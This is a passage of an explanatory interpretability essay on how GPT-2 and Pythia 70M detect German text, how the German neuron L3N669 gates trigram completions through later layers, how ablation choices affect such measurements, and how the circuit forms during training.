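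This is good evidence that the six heads compute something close to a weighted average of token evidence. It is weaker evidence about the neurons' full activations, because the comparison leaves out the other six heads and the direct effect of the current token. The earlier post compares whole neurons, and its predictions at individual positions are off by about 0.5, although they mostly match the model on whether a neuron is active.

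The approximation is worse for texts with unusual proportions of common words. For the Bible, for example, the formula systematically underestimates the contribution to neuron 1710, which detects religious text. Code also gives outlying denominators in heads 6 and 8, and a Java program gives one in head 2. Gibson suggests calibrating on a program when studying code. German text would probably need its own calibration too, since it contains almost none of the English stop words that affect these heads.

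Fixing the current token as "the" is another simplification. Heads 0 and 2 seem to change the most when the current token changes, so the evidence values may differ at "die". All of these measurements also come from the first layer of one model, where the heads receive individual tokens. Heads in later layers receive vectors that earlier heads and neurons have changed.

### Averages and thresholds in other models

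Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, found a similar design in a model trained on Python code. They forced most of the model's weights to zero, so that each neuron has few enough connections for a person to follow. The model has to close a list with one bracket if it is flat and with two if it is nested. One attention head detects opening brackets and averages the result over the whole context. A second attention head, rather than an MLP neuron, then applies a threshold to this average.

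The researchers used this description to predict that the model would make mistakes on longer lists. A fixed number of brackets makes up a smaller share of a longer list, so the average falls in inverse proportion to the length and should eventually drop below the threshold. The model did fail on longer lists, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. Correctly predicting a new error is stronger evidence for a mechanism than a good fit to typical text.

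An average over tokens suits language detection because the proportion of German tokens identifies German text, and this proportion stays about the same however long the text is. An average is a poor way to count brackets, since it dilutes their number as the text gets longer. The same dilution would be a problem for a short German quotation in a long English document, which is a reason for weights that decrease with distance.

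Work on multilingual models also suggests that evidence from single tokens comes first. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained small models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. They used a relative of the sparse autoencoder to break the models' MLP computations down into dictionary features. Early language-specific features often responded to particular tokens, while features in the last layers obtained the language roughly linearly from early features and token vectors. This fits the idea that models identify a language by adding up evidence from tokens. But the method treats each head's attention weights as given when it traces influence between features, so it cannot explain why a head spreads its attention widely.

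### The German neuron in Pythia

The corresponding circuit in Pythia 70M is mostly unknown. Quirke and colleagues refer to a German detection circuit that ends in L3N669, but they studied the neuron's effects and its development during training, not how earlier layers compute its input. They found that its activation separates German from English with an F1 of 0.97. Each test example was a single activation, not an average over a passage, so the neuron must distinguish the languages even on most of the tokens they share, such as punctuation and names. It could hardly do this without information from earlier tokens.

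Pythia's design limits where the averaging can happen. Gurnee and colleagues note that because attention and the MLP run in parallel, the first neurons that can use context are in the second layer, and the circuit cannot be an exact copy of the one in GPT-2. For the same reason, L3N669, in the fourth layer, cannot use the output of its own layer's attention. Its information about earlier tokens must come through the attention heads of the first three layers.

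Those three layers could identify German in more than one way. First-layer heads could average the raw tokens, as in GPT-2. Or first-layer neurons could measure how strongly each token suggests German, and heads in the second or third layer could average the results. Later heads could also average evidence from n-grams, which would help with German because two fragments together often identify a word that neither identifies alone. In an earlier post, Gibson found many second-layer heads in GPT-2 whose attention seems to depend almost entirely on position, and suggested that they might average bigrams in this way.

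The method used on GPT-2 does not transfer easily to Pythia. Pythia uses rotary encoding, which rotates part of each attention head's internal vectors by angles that depend on position, whereas GPT-2 adds a position vector to the token vector. As a result, Pythia's attention scores do not split neatly into a position part and a content part. For example, a head could favour one token at even positions and another at odd ones. After a preliminary look at Pythia, Gibson could not rule out such behaviour.

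A head can still average with rotary encoding. Some rotations are so slow that they hardly change over 50 tokens, and a head that relies on them can attend broadly. Pythia also rotates only a quarter of each head's dimensions, so the rest need not depend on position. Rotary encoding is an obstacle to analyzing the head, but experiments could get around it.

*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) identifies heads that carry the language of the context in other models. It replaces a French, German, Italian or Spanish context with an English one while keeping the language of the continuation the same. This control matters because the language a model reads can differ from the one it has to write. In translation, for instance, *Translation Heads* (2026) finds a few heads that mainly identify the language to write in. A similar experiment on Pythia 70M could measure the input to L3N669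 instead of the model's output. The first three layers have only 24 attention heads, so a researcher could replace each head's output on German text with its output on English text and see which replacements turn the German neuron off.

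## How the German neuron changes the next-token prediction

The German neuron, L3N669, is in layer 3 of Pythia 70M, so only the last two layers, 4 and 5, come after it. Its output is added to the residual stream and can change the prediction in two ways. It directly raises some logits and lowers others, because it stays in the stream until the model computes them. It is also part of the input to the attention heads and MLP neurons in the last two layers, so it can change what they add to the stream.

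The direct route favours the same tokens at every position where the neuron is active. An effect that depends on both the language and the last few tokens has to pass through a later layer. In the fully trained model, Quirke and colleagues found that L3N669 directly raises the logits of common German tokens, and that the contextual n-grams depend on it through later units.

### Replacing German with English

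Holding L3N669 at its average activation on English text raises the loss on German text by more than 10%, but how to interpret this increase depends on the replacement value.

The simplest replacement is zero, which Gurnee and colleagues used for the French neuron. But *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is arbitrary, and there is no general reason to expect it to be neutral. If a neuron's activation is always between 9 and 11, later layers can come to rely on the constant 10 as part of their bias. Setting the neuron to zero then removes that constant as well as the small variation that carried information.

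Mean ablation avoids this by fixing the component at its average over some reference text. The average keeps whatever is constant in the reference text and removes whatever varies. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, used it to study how GPT-2 Small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The model has to detect that "John" occurs twice. Every sentence of this type repeats a name, so averaging over them would have kept the information about repetition that the researchers wanted to remove. They instead averaged over sentences with the same structure but three different names.

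The choice of reference text matters just as much for a context neuron. Replacing L3N669's activation with its average over German text would leave the neuron on and remove only its variation between tokens. The ablation uses the average over English text instead, so later layers receive a value typical of English at every position of a German speech.

Pinning L3N669 to its English average both removes the information that the text is German and inserts false information. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call these two kinds of damage deletion and spoofing. Spoofing can make the model process one input as if it were another, or put it in a state that never occurred in training. Here, the tokens are still German and other neurons still respond to them as German, but the most influential German neuron has the value it would have in English.

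Spoofing can account for much of an ablation's effect. Li and Janson looked for the constant that does the least damage, which they call optimal ablation:

$$a^*=\arg\min_a\ \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathcal{L}(x,a)\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{L}(x,a)$ measures how far the model's output on input $x$ moves from its normal output when the component is set to $a$. No constant carries information about the particular input, so if another constant does more damage than $a^*$, the excess must come from spoofing. On the task with Mary and John, the best constant did 33% as much damage as mean ablation for the median component, and 11% as much as zero ablation. Those components were attention heads and whole MLP layers, so the percentages don't carry over to a single neuron. A similar test on L3N669 would need a mixture of German and English text. On German text alone, the best constant would probably be close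 to the neuron's usual German value, and would preserve the information about the language.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, place all such replacements on one scale. They worked with pairs of true and false statements, but the scale also suits two languages. If $a_G$ and $a_E$ are the neuron's average activations on German and English, a replacement value $v$ has the dose

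$$\lambda(v)=\frac{2v-a_G-a_E}{a_G-a_E}.$$

The neuron's usual German value is a dose of +1, the midpoint between the languages is 0, and the English average is −1. Quirke and colleagues moved the neuron from +1 to −1, replacing its German value with the English average. Removing the difference between the languages would have moved it only to 0.

The English average can be strong evidence against German, even though it could be seen as a natural default because about 97% of the training text is English and an average over all of it would be almost the same. If L3N669 is active on 97% of German tokens and 3% of English ones, which would match its measured F1 of 0.97, then finding it inactive lowers the odds that the text is German by a factor of about 32. A later layer that has adapted to this neuron will therefore respond to the pinned value as evidence against German. The 10% measures how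 much the model's predictions suffer when one neuron indicates the wrong language, and it probably overstates how much they would suffer if the neuron gave no information at all.

### Two runs for each route

Quirke and colleagues adapted a method from *The Hydra Effect* to separate the two routes. Each measurement requires running the model twice on the same text.

To measure the direct effect, they first ran the model normally on German text and stored the output of every component after L3N669. In a second run, they fixed the neuron at its English average and replaced the later components' outputs with the stored ones, so only the change in the neuron's own contribution reached the logits.

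Measuring the indirect effect took two runs. The first fixed L3N669 at its English value and stored the later components' outputs. The second left the neuron alone and inserted those stored outputs, so the neuron's own contribution was intact, but the later components behaved as if it had its English value.

Let $a$ be the normal activation and $\tilde a$ the English average, and let $M(a)$ stand for the outputs of all later components when the neuron has the value $a$. If $L(a, M)$ is the loss, the effects are

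$$\text{direct}=L(\tilde a, M(a))-L(a,M(a)),$$

$$\text{indirect}=L(a, M(\tilde a))-L(a,M(a)),$$

$$\text{total}=L(\tilde a, M(\tilde a))-L(a,M(a)).$$

The first two add up to the third for the logits, provided the scale of the final normalisation stays fixed, because the final stream is a sum of contributions. They generally don't add up for the loss, because it is a curved function of the logits. Suppose there are only two candidate tokens, and the correct one's logit is normally 4 higher than the other's, with the direct and indirect routes supplying 2 each. When the difference is $d$, the loss is $\ln(1+e^{-d})$.

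| Route removed | Lead | Loss | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 0.02 | – |
| Direct | 2 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Indirect | 2 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Both | 0 | 0.69 | 0.67 |

In this example, each route can largely compensate for the loss of the other, and removing both does three times as much damage as we would expect from the separate figures. It therefore makes little sense to assign a percentage of the 10% to the direct route. On ordinary German text, Quirke and colleagues found large increases in loss from each route.

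The indirect effect includes every path the neuron's output can take through layer 4, layer 5, or both, whether through attention or MLP neurons. Because the experiment pins the neuron at every position, this includes cases in which a later attention head would have carried the neuron's output from an earlier token to the current one. The direct effect excludes these cases because it cannot cross positions.

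Other studies define the direct effect differently. Wang and colleagues, who were interested in attention heads, counted a path through an MLP as direct if it avoided other heads. By their definition, an MLP neuron that completes a German word in response to L3N669 would be part of the direct effect.

The indirect effect is also a net figure, since some later components may reduce the damage. In the middle layers of the model in *The Hydra Effect*, such responses restored about 70% of the logits lost when an attention layer was ablated. Ahmad and colleagues argue that the components responsible push against a signal all the time, so when an ablation weakens the signal, their opposition weakens too. They call these components counterweights, and they call components that pass the signal on relays. Of the 68 directions in their four models that reliably responded to the intervention, 52 were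 counterweights and 16 were relays. The ratio may differ elsewhere, because they had selected directions associated with words for truth and falsity. A unit that completes German n-grams only when L3N669 is active is a relay. If the neuron also has counterweights, its relays contribute more than the indirect effect shows.

### The direct boost to German tokens

The direct route is simple enough to calculate from the weights. The model has a vector $u_t$ for every token $t$ in the vocabulary, and the token's logit is the dot product of that vector with the final, normalised stream. The neuron's logit weight for the token is therefore

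$$\ell_t = w^{\text{out}}\cdot u_t,$$

and pinning the neuron changes the token's logit by $(\tilde a-a)\,\ell_t/s$, where $s$ is the scale of the final normalisation. Only differences between tokens matter. If $\ell_t$ were the same for the whole vocabulary, the neuron would shift every logit equally and the probabilities would stay as they were.

Gurnee and colleagues applied this calculation to neurons that always activate on sentence-ending punctuation. Most capitalised tokens had positive weights and most lowercase ones had negative weights, as one would expect before a new sentence. The lowercase tokens with the largest positive weights included "amazon" and "wordpress", which suggests that the neurons also help with web addresses, where a full stop does not end a sentence. Someone looking only at the neurons' inputs might have missed this role.

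To study L3N669, Quirke and colleagues took the 200 most frequent tokens in the German and in the English parts of EuroParl. They left out tokens without letters, such as numbers and punctuation, and tokens frequent in both languages, which left 188 tokens per language. On average, the neuron strongly raises the logits of the German tokens and has almost no direct effect on those of the English tokens.

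Raising the logits of German tokens is enough to move probability from English to German. A boost of $b$ logits multiplies a token's odds against any token without the boost by $e^b$. If a group of German tokens has a total probability of 50% and each gains one logit, their share rises to 73%. The share of all other tokens, including the English ones, falls to 27% even though their logits haven't changed.

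The neuron's effect by this route is close to a unigram correction, an adjustment for how common each token is in German regardless of the tokens before it. For example, if the neuron raises the logit of "und", it does so both after a complete noun, where "und" is plausible, and in the middle of a noun, where it is impossible. In the middle of a word, a general boost to common tokens can favour the wrong ones, and other components have to outweigh it.

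The average over 188 tokens is little guide to individual tokens, and it excludes the rarer pieces that make up most of the German vocabulary. Logit weights can also be a poor guide to a component's function. Ahmad and colleagues found directions whose weights clearly favoured words for truth or falsity but that either had no measurable effect on the model's verdicts or worked against them. For L3N669, the ablation supports the reading of the weights, because removing only the neuron's direct contribution raises the loss on German.

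### What addition cannot do

Boosting German tokens can correct many predictions. After "die", for example, the boost may be enough to rank a German noun above "of". But for some combinations of language and last token, adding separate boosts for each can't produce the right prediction.

Suppose a hypothetical tokenizer splits short words after the first letter. The text so far ends in "g" or "b", and the candidates for the next token are "ut" and "ot". The likely words are "gut" (good) and "bot" (offered) in German, and "got" and "but" in English. So after "g" the model should assign a higher probability to "ut" in German and to "ot" in English, and after "b" it should do the opposite.

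Let $D(x,c)$ be the logit of "ut" minus the logit of "ot" after the letter $x$ in language $c$. The model needs

$$D(g,\text{German})>0,\qquad D(b,\text{German})<0,$$

$$D(g,\text{English})<0,\qquad D(b,\text{English})>0.$$

Now suppose that the letter and the language each contribute separately, so that $D(x,c)=p(x)+q(c)$. In German, the difference between the two letters is

$$D(g,\text{German})-D(b,\text{German})=p(g)-p(b),$$

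which has to be positive. In English it is

$$D(g,\text{English})-D(b,\text{English})=p(g)-p(b),$$

which has to be negative. The language term cancels in both cases, so the same number would have to be positive and negative, which is impossible. If "g" favours "ut" more than "b" does in one language, it must do so in the other.

The language term can still flip the preference after one of the letters, or after both in the same direction, but not after both in opposite directions. The final normalisation doesn't change this, because dividing by a positive scale leaves the sign of $D$ unchanged (apart from a possible constant bias), and the softmax keeps the tokens in the same order. Some component must therefore respond nonlinearly to the combination of letter and language.

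### A gate from one neuron

An MLP neuron can supply that step. *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)* (2016) defines GELU, Pythia's nonlinearity, as $x\,\Phi(x)$, where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most $x$. For example, a hypothetical neuron in a later layer receives 1.0 when a certain n-gram has begun, another 1.0 when L3N669 is active, and a bias of −1.5.

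| N-gram evidence | Context | Input | GELU output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.15 |
| 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.15 |
| 0 | 0 | −1.5 | −0.10 |

The neuron's output is clearly positive only when both conditions hold. Its output weights can then raise the logit of the token that completes the n-gram. In the other three cases, they lower that logit slightly, because GELU is slightly negative for moderately negative inputs.

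The context changes the output by +0.50 if the n-gram has begun and by −0.05 if it has not. These two numbers would be equal in a purely additive model, and the difference between them allows the neuron to act as a gate.

Two such gates solve the problem of "gut" and "got". Suppose the default contributions suit English, with $D=-2$ after "g" and $D=+2$ after "b". One gate detects "g" in German and adds 8 times its output to $D$. The other detects "b" in German and subtracts 8 times its output.

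| Letter | Language | $D$ without gates | $D$ with gates | Preferred word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| g | English | −2 | −2.4 | got |
| g | German | −2 | +2.0 | gut |
| b | English | +2 | +2.4 | but |
| b | German | +2 | −2.0 | bot |

A gate can respond gradually. In the first example, if the context signal falls from 1 to 0.5, the output falls from 0.35 to 0, which is 69% of the way to its value without context. If all the neuron's input weights and its bias were four times as large, the output would fall from 1.95 to 0, or 98% of the way. Real components may respond even more gradually than the first neuron. Ahmad and colleagues found that the contributions of their relays and counterweights changed almost linearly as they reduced the signal from its normal value to its opposite. A line fitted to the contributions at three signal levels predicted those at the levels in between with a median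 error of 9% of each direction's range.

The same experiment would be easy to run on L3N669 by fixing its activation at several values between its German and English averages. If the later units behave like sharp gates, most of their German completions should disappear within a narrow range of those values. If the units respond in proportion to L3N669, even weak activation would partly support those completions. This would matter near the start of a German passage, when there is still little evidence that the text is German.

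The proof shows that a model needs a nonlinear step for pairs such as "gut" and "got", but not that the German n-grams in Pythia are of this kind. No common English word begins with "Vorschl", for instance, so a unit could complete "Vorschläge" (proposals) whatever the language of the text, without getting English words wrong. Quirke and colleagues suspect that the model gates such completions to reduce interference from unrelated text, but only an experiment can show whether it gates them at all.

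### The 189 trigrams

To find n-grams that depend on L3N669, Quirke and colleagues searched German text for tokens whose loss rose sharply through the indirect route when they pinned the neuron. This alone did not always lead to interesting n-grams, so they also required that the overall increase in loss be high, that the indirect increase exceed the direct one, and that the loss be low when the neuron was working normally. The last condition limits the search to completions the model knows.

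A token can meet all these conditions without being part of an n-gram. The model might have predicted it from the grammar of the sentence or the topic of the speech, or copied it from an earlier paragraph. Parliamentary speeches repeat many phrases, and attention heads can find an earlier occurrence of a phrase and predict the token that followed it. To remove this context, the researchers put each trigram after 20 tokens drawn at random from the 100 most frequent German tokens and measured the loss again.

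Such a prompt has little grammar or topic, and its random part is very unlikely to contain a rare word. But 20 common German tokens are enough to identify the language. If the model still predicts the third token of the trigram with confidence, it must be using little more than the first two tokens and the fact that the text is German.

Pinning L3N669 more than doubles the loss on the 189 trigrams in the final set, compared with an increase of a little over 10% on German text as a whole. Doubling the loss on a token squares its probability, since $-2\ln p=-\ln p^2$, so a probability of 0.8 falls to 0.64 and 0.5 falls to 0.25. Most of the increase comes from the neuron's indirect effect through later components. When those components behave as they would with the neuron at its English value, the model loses much of its ability to complete these trigrams, even though the direct boost to German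 tokens remains.

The selection partly guarantees this result, because it excluded any trigram whose loss rose mainly through the direct route. The 189 examples show that such completions exist and that the effect also occurs outside ordinary sentences. They cannot be used to estimate how many German n-grams depend on the neuron. Quirke and colleagues say that they cherry-picked the examples and make no claim about n-grams in general.

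A rough calculation suggests that completions like these cannot explain the whole increase in loss on German text. If the average loss on German text is 2.5, a 10% increase adds 0.25 per token. If the loss on a typical contextual trigram rises from 0.3 to 0.6, each one adds 0.3, so these trigrams would have to end at about 42% of all tokens to produce even half of the overall increase. The true numbers may be different, but only trigrams with a low normal loss were selected, so doubling that loss adds only a modest amount. The rest of the increase presumably comes from the direct boost, from weaker effects on many other n-grams, and from functions of L3N669 that nobody has identified.

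### Which units complete the trigrams

The units that predict how the trigrams continue are in the later MLP layers. Quirke and colleagues note that the contextual n-grams are not aligned with single neurons, so we should not expect to find one neuron per trigram. The gate in the example simplifies what several neurons do together.

Much the same arithmetic applies to a group of neurons. For example, ten later neurons might each receive a signal from L3N669 and some evidence for the first two tokens of a trigram, and each raise the correct third token by a tenth of the necessary amount. Other n-grams would activate each of these neurons too, but no other n-gram would activate all ten. Removing one neuron would lower the boost by only 10%, so ablating them one at a time would show only small effects. Pinning L3N669 would lower the input to all ten at once. This would explain how a completion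 can depend heavily on a single context neuron without depending much on any single neuron after it. It also fits the earlier finding that several neurons jointly detect "social security", although Gurnee and colleagues found those in an early layer.

The two-run method cannot show which neurons belong to such a group, because it replaces the outputs of all later components together. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues developed for their study of GPT-2 Small, is more selective. It changes what one component sends to a chosen target and leaves its other connections intact. Pythia 70M has only 4,096 MLP neurons and 16 attention heads after L3N669, so researchers could fix what the neuron sends to each one separately and see which matter for a given trigram. They could then test the neurons with small individual effects in groups.

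It is also unclear how typical L3N669 is. It had the largest effect of all the German neurons in the search, and all the evidence comes from one small model and from parliamentary German. In an earlier abstract, Quirke and colleagues described unlocking contextual n-grams as one role of the neuron, and in the full paper they are still unsure whether it contributes to other circuits. They suggest either identifying all of those circuits or showing that the effects on single tokens and n-grams are enough to explain the neuron's influence. To test the second option, researchers could let L3N669 act normally on the logits and on the units that complete n-grams, but hold its contribution to everything else fixed. Any remaining increase in the loss on German would have to come from another use of the neuron.

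## The order in which the German circuit forms during training

The trained Pythia 70M needs L3N669, its German neuron, to complete certain German trigrams. To find out whether the neuron or the completions came first, Quirke and colleagues repeated their measurements on checkpoints saved during training. Both appeared within roughly the first 2% of the run, when the completions worked without the neuron. The completions came to depend on the neuron gradually over the rest of training.

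### Checkpoints and training steps

Quirke and colleagues date events by checkpoint number, and the gap between neighbouring checkpoints varies from one training step to 1,000. The research group that developed the model lists the steps in its documentation, EleutherAI's *Pythia-70M*. If we number the checkpoints from zero, checkpoint $k$ comes from step

$$s(k)=\begin{cases}0 & k=0\\ 2^{k-1} & 1\le k\le 10\\ 1000\,(k-10) & k\ge 11.\end{cases}$$

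Each step processes about 2.1 million tokens, which gives the following timeline.

| Checkpoint | Step | Tokens seen | What Quirke and colleagues observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 10 | 512 | 1.1 billion | Loss on English and German falls sharply; the model learns nearly all the trigrams; many German neurons appear |
| 13 | 3,000 | 6.3 billion | L3N669 separates German from English with an F1 of 0.9 |
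| about 15 | 5,000 | 10 billion | Most of the other German neurons have stopped separating the languages |
| 20 | 10,000 | 21 billion | Ablating L3N669 raises the loss on German by 0.4% |
| 30 | 20,000 | 42 billion | L3N669 reaches an F1 of 0.97; until about now, ablating it has hardly affected the trigrams |
| 100 | 90,000 | 189 billion | Ablating L3N669 raises the loss on German by over 10% |
| 153 | 143,000 | 300 billion | Ablating L3N669 more than doubles the loss on the trigrams |

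The conversion assumes that the researchers counted from zero and used the retrained Pythia models. Counting from one would change little, moving checkpoint 10 to step 256 and later checkpoints 1,000 steps earlier. The model version matters more, because Biderman and colleagues added the closely spaced early checkpoints only when they retrained the suite. In the original release, checkpoint 10 would fall at about step 10,000. Quirke and colleagues suspect that the learning-rate warm-up helped cause the changes around checkpoint 10, which makes sense only for the retrained models because the warm-up ended long before step 10,000.

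### The first few thousand steps

Around checkpoint 10 (step 512), the model acquires most of its general ability in both languages. Its loss on the 189 German trigrams falls at the same time, and only slightly afterwards. The model has seen very little German by then. EuroParl makes up 0.73% of the Pile, so if its 21 languages had equal shares, the model would have seen roughly 400,000 German tokens from it, plus any German in other sources.

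L3N669 also develops largely during this period, a little later than the other German neurons. Their F1 scores mostly peak around checkpoint 10, while its score keeps rising until checkpoint 30. When the researchers ablated it at these early checkpoints, the model still completed the trigrams almost as well.

Quirke and colleagues call the changes around checkpoint 10 a phase transition, meaning a sudden change in what the model can do. The learning rate may have contributed to the suddenness, since its schedule could make steady learning look abrupt. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026) describes the schedule: the rate rises linearly for the first 1,430 steps, ending between checkpoints 11 and 12, and then falls slowly to a tenth of its peak. The learning rates of the first 512 steps, up to checkpoint 10, add up to about 92 steps at the peak rate, while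 those of the next 488 steps, up to checkpoint 11, add up to about 258. Pythia's training method, Adam, makes updates roughly in proportion to the learning rate, so the weights can move almost three times as far between checkpoints 10 and 11 as in all the training before.

Evidence from other models is indirect. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained nine more copies of each of the five smallest Pythia models with different random seeds. They measured how much the models' representations of grammar and meaning changed from one checkpoint to the next. The change peaked around step 2,000, soon after the end of the warm-up, and then declined roughly in line with the learning rate. However, the checkpoints also get further apart up to that point, which by itself would make early changes seem to speed up.

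In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained three 31-million-parameter models that differed only in the learning rate of the readout, the matrix that converts the final residual stream into logits. Raising this rate made the readout develop earlier, so the learning rate can affect when an early change happens. But they trained each model only once, and the result concerns the readout, not MLP neurons. One could test the suspicion about the warm-up by changing its length and checking whether the German neurons and the trigrams appear at a different time.

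The readout also complicates the timeline, because until it settles, a model can hold information that its predictions do not show. He et al. fitted one sparse dictionary to the readout weights from 32 checkpoints to follow each feature through training. In three larger Pythia models, the readout reorganised most between steps 512 and about 1,600. At step 1,000, Pythia 1B incorrectly ranked "is" above "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". When the researchers applied the finished model's readout to the same internal state, "are" ranked higher.

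A fall in the loss can therefore reflect when the readout developed rather than when earlier layers did. The units that complete the German trigrams may have existed before step 512 without yet having much effect on the predictions. This problem does not affect the F1 scores, because the probe uses a neuron's activation directly. It also cannot easily explain the growing dependence on L3N669, because most of that growth comes after step 10,000, long after the readout's main reorganisation in the models that He and colleagues studied.

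### How the two parts became connected

At step 10,000, L3N669 already separated German from English with an F1 above 0.9, but ablating it raised the loss on German by only 0.4%. By step 90,000, ablating it raised that loss by over 10%, though the neuron's F1 had risen by at most a few hundredths.

An F1 score doesn't measure signal strength, though, because the probe fits its threshold to each neuron. A neuron with activations of 0.1 on German and 0 on English scores as well as one with activations of 10 and 0. Later layers may have learned to respond more strongly to L3N669, but the neuron's activations or output weights may also have grown. Comparing the sizes of the activations and output weights across the checkpoints would show how much each contributed.

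The trigrams changed in a similar way. Before checkpoint 30, ablating L3N669 had a negligible effect on them. The extra loss from ablation then rose gradually until it exceeded 100% of their normal loss, which stayed almost flat. As a hypothetical example, a trigram might have a loss of 0.30 at step 10,000, and 0.31 with the neuron ablated. At the end of training, those losses might be 0.29 and 0.60. Someone who looked only at the model's ordinary predictions after the first few thousand steps would miss this growing dependence on the neuron.

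Quirke and colleagues call the result a second-order circuit, because it connects circuits that had already formed and were useful on their own. In their earlier abstract, they called it a "hierarchical feature". One of the original circuits detects German and ends in L3N669, which directly raises the logits of common German tokens. The other recognises the beginnings of German n-grams and raises the logits of their continuations.

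The evidence that each circuit had its own use is stronger for the n-grams than for the neuron. The model predicted the trigrams well at a stage when ablating L3N669 made almost no difference to them, so the completions worked without it. The neuron contributed little at that time. As far as ablating a single neuron can show, the model's predictions of German gained at most 0.4% from it at step 10,000. A direct boost to German tokens could still have helped the neuron to form, since training can reinforce even a small reduction in loss, but the neuron was far less important than it later became.

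How gradual the connection looks depends partly on whether training steps are plotted on a linear or logarithmic scale. If the early transition ran from checkpoint 8 to checkpoint 12 (step 128 to step 2,000), it took about 1,900 steps, while the growth from 0.4% to over 10% took 80,000. On a logarithmic axis, which many plots of training use, the early transition would look longer, because it would span a factor of 16 and the later growth a factor of 9. The difference in loss doesn't depend on the axis. The model becomes much better at predicting German during the early transition, but the later connection brings no comparable improvement on the trigrams.

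This matters for the quantization model of neural scaling, a hypothesis that Michaud and colleagues proposed in 2023. According to this hypothesis, a model's abilities consist of many discrete pieces, each learned in a short transition, and an ability that seems to improve gradually is a sum of pieces learned at different times. When the average dependence reaches half of its final value, every trigram may depend on the neuron half as much as it eventually will, or half of the trigrams may already depend on it fully and the others not at all. In the second case, 189 sudden changes would produce a smooth average. Following each trigram separately would distinguish these cases, although a single trigram could also depend on several units that connected at different times.

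Quirke and colleagues do not claim to have refuted the hypothesis, which concerns abilities that lower the loss. They think circuits that only rearrange a model's internal workings may develop differently.

The researchers selected the trigrams because they depend on L3N669 in the finished model. A set selected this way would show a rise towards the end of training even if each n-gram's dependence merely drifted up and down. The result for German text as a whole argues against this explanation, because the effect still grew about 25-fold on tokens that were not selected for their dependence on the neuron. But some n-grams may have depended on L3N669 for a time and then stopped. Finding them would require repeating the selection at an earlier checkpoint, such as step 40,000.

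### German neurons that do not last

L3N669 is one of 229 neurons, nearly 2% of the model's MLP neurons, that passed the cutoff for German neurons at one or more checkpoints. Most stayed above the cutoff only briefly. Their scores fell steeply between checkpoints 10 and 15 (steps 512 to 5,000), and the researchers describe them as quickly repurposed. A few stayed above it and gradually became important for predicting German, L3N669 most of all.

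Ablating most of these neurons hardly changed the loss, but this is weak evidence that the model never used the ones that disappeared. The researchers report the losses at every tenth checkpoint, which leaves no measurement between steps 512 and 10,000, when most of these neurons lost their role. The test would have missed a neuron that mattered only at step 2,000. At step 512, the readout may also not have developed enough to turn information about the language into better predictions.

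The effects may also have been small because many neurons indicated German at once and duplicated one another. Ablating the whole group at steps 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 would be a much better test of whether the early model used them.

Networks that classify images also have neurons that become selective early and then largely lose this property. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, followed them in ResNet-50, a network they trained to sort photographs into the classes of the ImageNet collection. They measured selectivity with the index

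$$SI=\frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{\text{rest}}+\epsilon},$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is the neuron's average activation on the class that activates it most, $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its average on all other classes, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A neuron that responds equally to every class scores 0, and one that responds only to images of one class scores almost 1. With an average of 3 on that class and 1 on the rest, it would score 0.5.

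Average selectivity rose sharply during the first of 90 passes through the images. Over the next few passes, it fell in the early and middle layers but stayed high in the last layers. Ablating the most selective neurons in the early and middle layers generally did more damage at the beginning of training than at the end. But even at the beginning, it did less damage than ablating randomly chosen neurons in those layers.

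The researchers then added a penalty on selectivity to the training loss. When the penalty applied to the early and middle layers from the start, the final network was significantly less accurate. When it began after the first pass or later, accuracy barely fell. A network penalized for only the first few passes took more than 20 further passes to recover. Early selectivity therefore helped the network learn, even though the finished network did not need most of it.

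Ranadive and colleagues suggest that early in training, the network behaves almost like a linear function, so its layers all learn similar crude shortcuts to the answer. Something similar could happen in Pythia. If the difference between German and English is at first one of the largest in the residual stream, many neurons will separate the languages without being specialised to do so, and will stop as the stream comes to carry more varied information. This would explain why so many neurons separate the languages early on and why each has so little effect.

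The comparison is limited because the image neurons detect the answers the network must give, while "this text is German" is a property of the input. Ablation also showed that the image neurons had some importance early in training, and the published measurements on Pythia do not show this for German. But the penalty experiment shows that a neuron can be unnecessary for current predictions and still affect how the rest of the network develops, which ablation alone cannot detect. One could test for such an effect by adding a similar penalty on German selectivity while training Pythia 70M. According to Biderman and colleagues, the whole run took 510 GPU-hours, so the first 5,000 steps would take about 18.

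In BLOOM-560M, a multilingual model, language information also becomes less widespread during training, but much later. Riemenschneider and Frank (2025), in *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, trained probes to identify the language from the internal state at one random token of a sentence. At step 1,000, the probes did well in every layer. By step 400,000, their accuracy had dropped to 57% in the first layer and had also fallen in the middle layers, but it was about the same as before in the last layers.

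Riemenschneider and Frank attribute the decline to compression. During training, the model increasingly uses the same neurons for a concept such as "house" in different languages, and its middle layers carry less information about which language the text is in. Their probes could combine all the numbers in a layer, so the drop means the information became harder to extract. The fall in Pythia's F1 scores means only that fewer single neurons separate the languages, so the information could have remained in combinations of neurons. The decline also came later in BLOOM, whose layers were still uniformly good for identifying the language at step 10,000, when most of Pythia's temporary German neurons had already gone.

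### N-grams over the course of training

The early learning of trigrams fits a broader pattern. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) compares the predictions of more than 1,400 checkpoints with n-gram statistics from the models' training text. The checkpoints came from transformers, including Pythia models of all sizes, and from two other architectures, Mamba and RWKV. The researchers calculated the correlation between the model's log-probability for each English word in a test set and the word's probability given the previous $n-1$ words, for $n$ from 1 to 5.

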